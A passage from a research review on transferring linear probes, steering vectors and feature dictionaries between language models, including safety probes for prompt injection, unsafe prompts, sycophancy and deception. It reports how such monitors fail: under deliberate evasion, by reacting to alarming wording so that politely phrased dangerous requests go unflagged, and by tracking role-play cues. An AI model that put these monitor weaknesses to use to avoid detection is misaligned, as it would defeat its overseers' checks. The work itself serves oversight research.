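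The choice of anchor texts can matter more than their number. On a dataset unlike its training data, a probe for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) had an AUROC of 0.78 with 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors. Using 5,000 SQuAD sentences raised this to 0.85, while 600 texts that mixed prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages raised it to 0.89. Unlabelled statements in the TruthfulQA format raised the truthfulness result from 0.81 to 0.86, partly because they shared the test's template.

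### How much labelling a moved probe saves

A team could instead label a few examples and train a probe directly on the new model. Alpman and Altun estimated how many labelled examples the new probe would need to match one moved from a single source model: 4 or fewer for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. A second estimate in the same paper gives 6, 28, 13 and 53, so these numbers are rough. Averaging several source models raised the number to more than 64 for hh-rlhf and MATH-500. For properties that a person can judge from the prompt alone, moving a probe saves perhaps an afternoon of labelling.

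A good AUROC also doesn't give the team a threshold for raising an alarm. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, the moved probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the target's own probes flagged 27%. When they set thresholds on safe XSTest prompts instead, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, the moved probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and the target's own probes caught 86%. Moved logistic probes caught only 51%. The moved probes also did worse when someone deliberately tried to evade them.

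### When the label depends on the model

A prompt is unsafe regardless of which model reads it, but models differ in whether they give in to a user's mistaken opinion. Alpman and Altun tested a label that depends on the model in this way, sycophancy, counting a prompt as positive if the target model changed its answer to agree with the user. Moving a mean-difference probe lowered its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71, and moving a logistic probe lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.62.

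A moved probe can fail here for two reasons. The two models may behave differently on the same prompt, so even a perfect predictor of one is wrong about the other. The probe's direction may also not work on the target model's activations. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun added an intermediate step in which they applied the probe to the source model's activations but scored it against the target's behaviour.

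| Activations | Behaviour to predict | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.781 | 0.822 |
| Source | Target | 0.758 | 0.695 |
| Target, after the move | Target | 0.707 | 0.624 |

The drop from the first row to the second comes from disagreement between the labels, and the drop from the second to the third comes from the lost direction. The first row equals the average for the targets' own probes, because every model is a source as often as it is a target. Label disagreement accounts for 31% of the total drop for mean-difference probes and 64% for logistic ones.

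Alpman and Altun also looked at only the prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' own answers. There the mean-difference probe scored 0.913, 0.800 and 0.798 in the three rows, so 98% of the loss came from label disagreement and the rest from moving the probe. But the last two figures suggest that the probe may not detect a state that any model enters when it is about to give in. If it did, it should predict the target's behaviour better from the target's activations than from the source's, and it did not. Perhaps it detects something about the prompt that makes most models give in, such as how doubtful the claim is. Or the benefit of using the target's own activations may have been cancelled out because the probe's direction fits the target less well.

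The split is also imprecise. The test covered 32 claims and 12 pairs among four models. For mean-difference probes on all prompts, the uncertainty range for the share due to label disagreement includes zero.

### Describing a text by its distance from others

Some labels that depend on behaviour do transfer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided fitting a map altogether. They ran the same anchor texts a1, …, ak through every model and described each new text x by its angles to the anchors:

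r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a1)), …, angle(h(x), h(ak))]

A relative representation describes an input by a list of the angles between the model's activation for that input and its activations for k reference inputs. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged, and the list has k entries however wide the model is. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore be used on another's without retraining. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they did not have to decide which layers correspond.

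They drew 300 or 600 anchors from each task's training data and moved probes within pools of four or six models. The table gives the AUROC after choosing the source probe that had worked best on the other models in the pool.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose on a trivia question | At least 0.995 | 0.983 to 0.999 |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe, curated prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
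| Whether the model's response is unsafe, real conversations | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

All of these labels depend on what the model does, yet they transferred better than sycophancy. One likely reason is that much of the label can be inferred from the text. The safety probes read the response itself, and a hard problem is hard for most models. The probe for the chosen option reads the activations just before the model writes its choice, when they must already encode the next token. Knowing that a label depends on behaviour is therefore not enough to predict that its probe will transfer poorly. How often the two models behave alike matters more, as does whether the probe reads the behaviour itself or only circumstances that usually lead to it.

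Some probes failed after being moved, with no obvious warning. Probes for mathematical correctness from other models scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. GPT-OSS therefore contained the information in a linear form, but the other models' probes did not detect it. Trivia probes moved to the same model worked well. On two-option TruthfulQA questions, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although that model's own probe worked well. Moved trivia probes generally did worse on models that answered fewer questions correctly, which might help a team anticipate such failures.

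These probes seem to rely on a fairly coarse correspondence between models. In one test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors matched across two models, and recovered only 20.7% of the matches from the distances between anchors. Probes using these mostly wrong matches still kept more than 90% of their AUROC. Many of the wrong matches were presumably between similar texts. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models share broad categories more than fine detail, though they compared images with text.

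Alpman and Altun compared the two methods, and their single-layer Procrustes map did considerably better. Over the four tests, moved mean-difference probes scored 0.88 with the map and 0.71 with relative representations, while moved logistic probes scored 0.82 and 0.71. However, they used SQuAD sentences as anchors for both methods, whereas Bakker and Louizos took anchors from the task itself. The map therefore worked better with neutral text, but relative representations may score higher with better anchors.

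### From a base model to its descendants

A probe may work without a map when the new model descends from the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The distilled model was the base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

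The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts.

A rotation of this size should do little harm. If each class forms a round cloud, a probe that is 30 degrees off keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, slightly more than their angles predicted, possibly because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so could not affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so distillation did not disturb the safety direction in particular.

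Like the merging of fine-tuned copies, this reflects inheritance and isn't evidence of convergence. When Bakker and Louizos applied ordinary probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth but were trained separately, the probes performed no better than chance.

Even between related models, a stable AUROC can hide a change that matters in practice. Here, the ranking of the probes' scores changed less than the scores themselves. On the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%.

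### Deception probes and role-play

A probe for deception would be among the most useful to move, because a model that lies convincingly gives no sign of it in its output. Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that such probes transfer between three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The method used relative representations with 48 neutral anchors, along with honest and false answers about 24 facts. The average AUROC over the six ordered pairs of models was 0.933.

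The honest answers followed short, direct questions, while the lies followed an instruction to play a role in a story where the true answer is wrong. A probe could therefore score well by detecting role-play. Nyoma acknowledges this and tested a second kind of lie, from a game in which the model must make the user believe something false. When both the model family and the kind of lie changed, the average fell to 0.821, so the role-play wording explains some, but not all, of the original result. However, both kinds of prompt ask for a falsehood, and the probe might detect that request instead of the lie.

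The role-play prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the padding itself may have caused the drop. Even so, a probe isn't detecting only deception if harmless filler can reverse its rankings.

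These results show that small models have partly similar representations of being told to say something false. It is still unclear whether they share a representation of deception. A better test would hold the prompt fixed and compare cases where the model chose to lie with those where it didn't.

### Shared concepts or shared wording

Any two competent language models represent the words of a prompt, so a probe that reacts to alarming words should transfer easily between them. The simplest way to check for this is to train a classifier on the text alone and give it the same test. Alpman and Altun used two such classifiers, one based on word counts and one on MiniLM, a small model that turns text into vectors.

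| Test | Word counts | MiniLM | Moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, same dataset as in training | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Prompt injection, new dataset | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful and benign requests from JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

In the first row, counting words does as well as reading another model's activations, so the high score is no evidence of a shared concept. The other rows are more informative, especially XSTest, because it uses the same alarming words in both classes. One of its safe prompts is about how to kill a Python process. On another 100 harmless prompts with trigger words, the text classifiers wrongly flagged 22% and 43%, and the moved probe flagged none.

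Tsatsos's results are less favourable. All the probes in the next table were trained on XSTest. The last column gives the share of benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
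| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On OR-Bench, the Llama probe barely beat the text classifier. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and cites Wang and colleagues, who found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Tsatsos tested these probes on the same models they were trained on, so the weakness existed before any transfer, and moving a probe to another model can preserve its mistakes as well as its successes.

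How much this matters depends on the question. If several models independently learn a direction for "sounds harmful" that goes beyond particular words, they have converged on something, even if it is not harmfulness. The text-only baseline is the right one for testing this convergence, ideally together with a probe moved between untrained networks, since Usama and Chang found that untrained models already respond alike to similar wording. An overseer also needs labelled examples in which tone and content disagree, because only these will reveal that a probe is tracking "sounds harmful" and will therefore miss a dangerous request in polite language on every model it is moved to.

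## Moving steering vectors and activations between models

A probe only reads a model's activations, so it works on a new model if its direction correlates with the right label there. A steering vector has to change what the new model does, and its effect depends on the layers after it. A map between activations contains no information about those layers. For example, network A from the start of the report computes relu(x1) − relu(x2), and a second network could have the same hidden units but add them. Every probe built on A returns the same values on the second network, but adding 1 to the second hidden unit lowers A's output by 1 and raises the other network's output by 1.

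Within a single model, the direction that best detects a property can also differ from the one that best steers the model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions in three chat models at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean-difference direction. In Gemma, the mean-difference direction hardly separated true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model towards true ones.

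### Two transfer rules

Suppose an invertible linear map M turns A's activations into B's. Adding a steering vector d to an activation h in A corresponds to changing B's activation from Mh to M(h + d) = Mh + Md, so the vector to add in B is Md. A probe w is instead multiplied by the transpose of the map from B to A, as before, and becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps its score the same.

Suppose B doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and take (1, 1) as the direction for both purposes.

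| | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1) | (6, 0.5) |
| Probe | (1, 1), with a score of 4 | (0.5, 2), with a score of 4 |
| Steering vector | (1, 1), which moves the activation to (4, 2) | (2, 0.5), which moves it to (8, 1) |

The map sends (4, 2) to (8, 1), so the two pushes are equivalent. Swapping the rules would make the probe return 12.25 instead of 4 and make the steering vector move B's activation to (6.5, 2.5). That point corresponds to (3.25, 5) in A, so almost the whole push would be along the second coordinate.

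If M is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so (M⁻¹)ᵀ = M and the two rules give the same vector. For example, a quarter turn sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1) under both rules. This is why Alpman and Altun needed only one rule for their Procrustes maps. Other linear maps need both. When the models have different widths, M has no exact inverse, so researchers usually fit a separate map in each direction.

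### Models from one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes, steering vectors and whole feature dictionaries between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. For each pair, they trained linear maps in both directions on web text, with a penalty that pushed the maps towards being inverses of each other. The first two numeric columns show how stitching the models together with these maps changed the language-modelling loss. The last two show how much variance the smaller model's dictionary left unexplained, first on that model and then on the larger one.

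| Models | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Unexplained, original | Unexplained, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9% | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8% | 21% | 42% |

Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the larger Pythia did about as well as probes trained on the larger model.

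When a dictionary is moved between models, its encoder directions move like probes because they detect features, while its decoder directions move like steering vectors because they write the features back. The moved dictionaries were too inaccurate to use without further changes, partly because a dictionary from a smaller model can span only as many dimensions as that model has, so it misses part of the larger model's activations.

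Moved dictionaries were still a good place to start training. For the Pythia pair, a dictionary that started from the moved one needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one trained from scratch. This includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is only about 1% of a full training run, but not for training the smaller model's dictionary, which must already exist. For small dictionaries, the method saves no computation. The features' directions also changed less during training than those of randomly initialized features. Since dictionaries vary so much between training runs, starting from the moved one might preserve some feature labels that training from scratch would lose.

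Chen and colleagues made each steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation on English text from its average activation on text in a target language. They added this vector while the Gemma models answered 163 prompts that did not ask for the target language. The table gives the share of answers in the target language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, moved from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, moved from 2B |
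|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Average of 20 languages | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The results are close to all or nothing. The German vector transferred almost perfectly, and the Czech vector did not transfer at all. Oddly, for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 9B model's own vector nearly failed while the transferred one worked. So a model's own vector is not always an upper limit on how well a transferred one can work, and the averages for the 9B model make transfer look better than it was.

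The maps were trained on web text, and vectors for languages that were more common in web text moved better. Vectors for following instructions about format moved less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because they computed the format vectors just after special chat markers, which were not in the maps' training data. Both patterns suggest that the maps, not only the models, limited how well vectors moved.

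### Probes and steering on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues used different models to test probes and to test steering vectors, so their results don't show which moves better. Sadeghi and Becker moved a regularised probe and a mean-difference steering vector among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts and a separate rule for each tool. They measured steering by the shift towards true answers or positive words, keeping the disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text small and fixed. The table gives each moved tool's performance as a share of what the target model's own probe or vector achieved, counting only above-chance performance for probes.

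| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count retaining 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By that standard, one comparison showed a shared probe without shared steering, two showed both as shared, and nine were inconclusive. The 12 comparisons also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect eight of them.

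The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC understates losses in a very good probe because it cannot exceed 1. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to class averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If a move cuts that separation by a third, the AUROC falls only to about 0.90, and the probe keeps 84% of its above-chance performance. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and steering kept a smaller percentage in nine of the 12 comparisons.

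The gap was clearer for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. Moved probes kept 82% to 92% of the separation. On questions the model was unsure about, moved steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the target's own vector produced. Steering probably moves less well than probing, but how much less is uncertain.

Using the right rule made a large difference. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance with the probe rule, but only −10% to 17% with the steering rule, where a negative figure means worse than guessing. Steering vectors moved by the probe rule did worse than those moved by the steering rule in all 12 comparisons. Researchers who used one rule for both tools could easily mistake the resulting error for a difference between the models.

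A moved vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors moved from Llama and Qwen to Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but achieved about 70% of its effect. Gemma's vector seems to contain a large component that has little to do with sentiment and that the moved vectors lack.

### What the map has seen

The maps may account for some of the lost steering. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this explanation by changing the text used to fit the map. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and moved the direction given by the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless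 requests. Adding this direction to a model makes it refuse harmless requests. The table gives the moved direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction.

| Texts used to fit the map | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests from other datasets | 88% |
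| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests like those that define the direction | 102% |

Random directions of the same size recovered about 1%. Just 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to reach 102%, and fitting the map did not require labels for which were which. Ordinary questions vary little in how harmful they are, so ridge regression shrinks this direction, as it shrank parts of Alpman and Altun's probes. Armstrong and colleagues used this to develop a coverage score that measures how much of a direction remains after this shrinking. The score requires no labels from the target model, and across more than 16,000 runs it tracked how well tools transferred between models.

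The jump to 102% matters more for engineering than as evidence of convergence. A map fitted on both kinds of request learns where each kind lies in the target model, so it will send the source's difference between the two close to the target's, even if the models have little else in common. A stitching layer can likewise move each class to wherever the receiving network needs it, and random directions don't control for this. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team could compute the refusal direction directly in the target from the same prompts. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that the models share something, and it falls within the 44% to 69% range that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.

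Other results conflict. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment by Syed (2026) in which a direction for misaligned behaviour, mapped across four model families, changed what the models did, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal (2026) tested 20 ordered pairs of models, and *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that moved vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time and the target models' own vectors 68.0%, which is not a significant difference. But this measure records only whether steering worked at the best strength for each pair, so it could miss a large loss of strength.

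Pairing each layer with only one other layer may also make transfer less effective. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) found across 42 ordered pairs of models that each layer of the target corresponds to a band of neighbouring layers in the source. Armstrong and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed the refusal direction from every layer of the target. A direction moved at a single layer was 82% as effective as the target's own, compared with 101% when each layer had a separate map and direction.

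### Inserting a whole activation state

Replacing an activation is a more drastic test than adding a steering vector to it. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran a question through one model, took its activations at the middle layer, and used a small neural network to translate them into a second model's activation space. The second model received only the prompt "Answer:", with the translated state replacing its own activation at the last token, and then wrote up to 25 tokens.

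To score the result, Cárdenas Piepereit ran the generated text through the second model and checked which of 20 questions the resulting activations most resembled. Random guessing would pick the source question 5% of the time. The control inserted the state from a different question. Each pair of models had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions. The second column of the table shows how often the translated state, before any insertion, was closest to the second model's own state for the same question.

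| Source and target | Right match before insertion | Right question after insertion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

All three translations were far better than chance, but only one had an effect when inserted, so a good match between activations did not predict whether inserting the translated ones would affect the second model. A fourth model, FLAN-T5, failed at the matching stage, so Cárdenas Piepereit left it out of the insertion test.

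The positive result is fragile. It rests on seven successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. With six successes, the p-value would have been above the usual threshold of 0.05. The calculation treats the trials as independent, although each question was used in three of them. The transferred information was also vague. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

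The failures are just as hard to interpret. Despite the paper's title, the test can't show that differences in architecture caused them, because all three models are transformers of the same general type and Mistral also differs from Phi-3 in size and instruction training. Cárdenas Piepereit lists both as possible causes, along with the choice of layer and the reduced numerical precision. Inserting Mistral's own activation for the question would have been a useful further control. If that also had no effect, the problem would be replacing a single activation rather than moving it between models.

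### Agreement about effects

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) more directly compared the effects of pushing activations in different models. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. This direction is calculated from the later layers, so it describes how the model uses its activations. Strictly, it transforms between models like a probe, because it measures how a score responds to a change. But Murphy and Brostow add it to activations like a steering vector, and a map between models can convert both probes and steering vectors correctly only if it is a rotation, up to scale.

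One study fitted a rotation for each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. A vector that steers a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so the study compared the side effects of the moved vector and the target model's own vector on 2,499 other words. In the middle layers, the two sets of side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and rotations fitted on mismatched words scored about zero. A rotation therefore accounts for most of what a linear map can carry between these models, and rescaling individual directions accounts for nearly all the rest.

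However, these correlations compare the effects of two vectors in the same target model. When each model received its own vector for a word, the side effects in different models had a correlation of only about 0.45. A moved vector can therefore act like the target's own vector but have different effects than it had in the source model. An overseer who has checked a steering vector's side effects in one model would have to check them again after moving the vector to another.

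*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes a two-way test that is stricter than ordinary stitching, which can succeed by using information that has no influence on the source network's own behaviour. The test learns a rotation for each network that separates the part of the activations that drives behaviour from the rest. It then swaps that part between the networks and checks whether each one behaves as if the value that part represents, such as a count of objects, had changed. Most of the experiments used small networks trained on counting tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for something like honesty in a large model.

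A probe can transfer between models as long as the target model contains the same information along a direction that the map between their activations can find. An intervention, such as adding a steering vector, also requires the target's later layers to respond to that direction as the source's do, with the same intended behaviour and side effects. A good fit between activations or a working probe can't establish this. Testing it requires applying the intervention to the target model and comparing its effects with those of random directions of the same strength.
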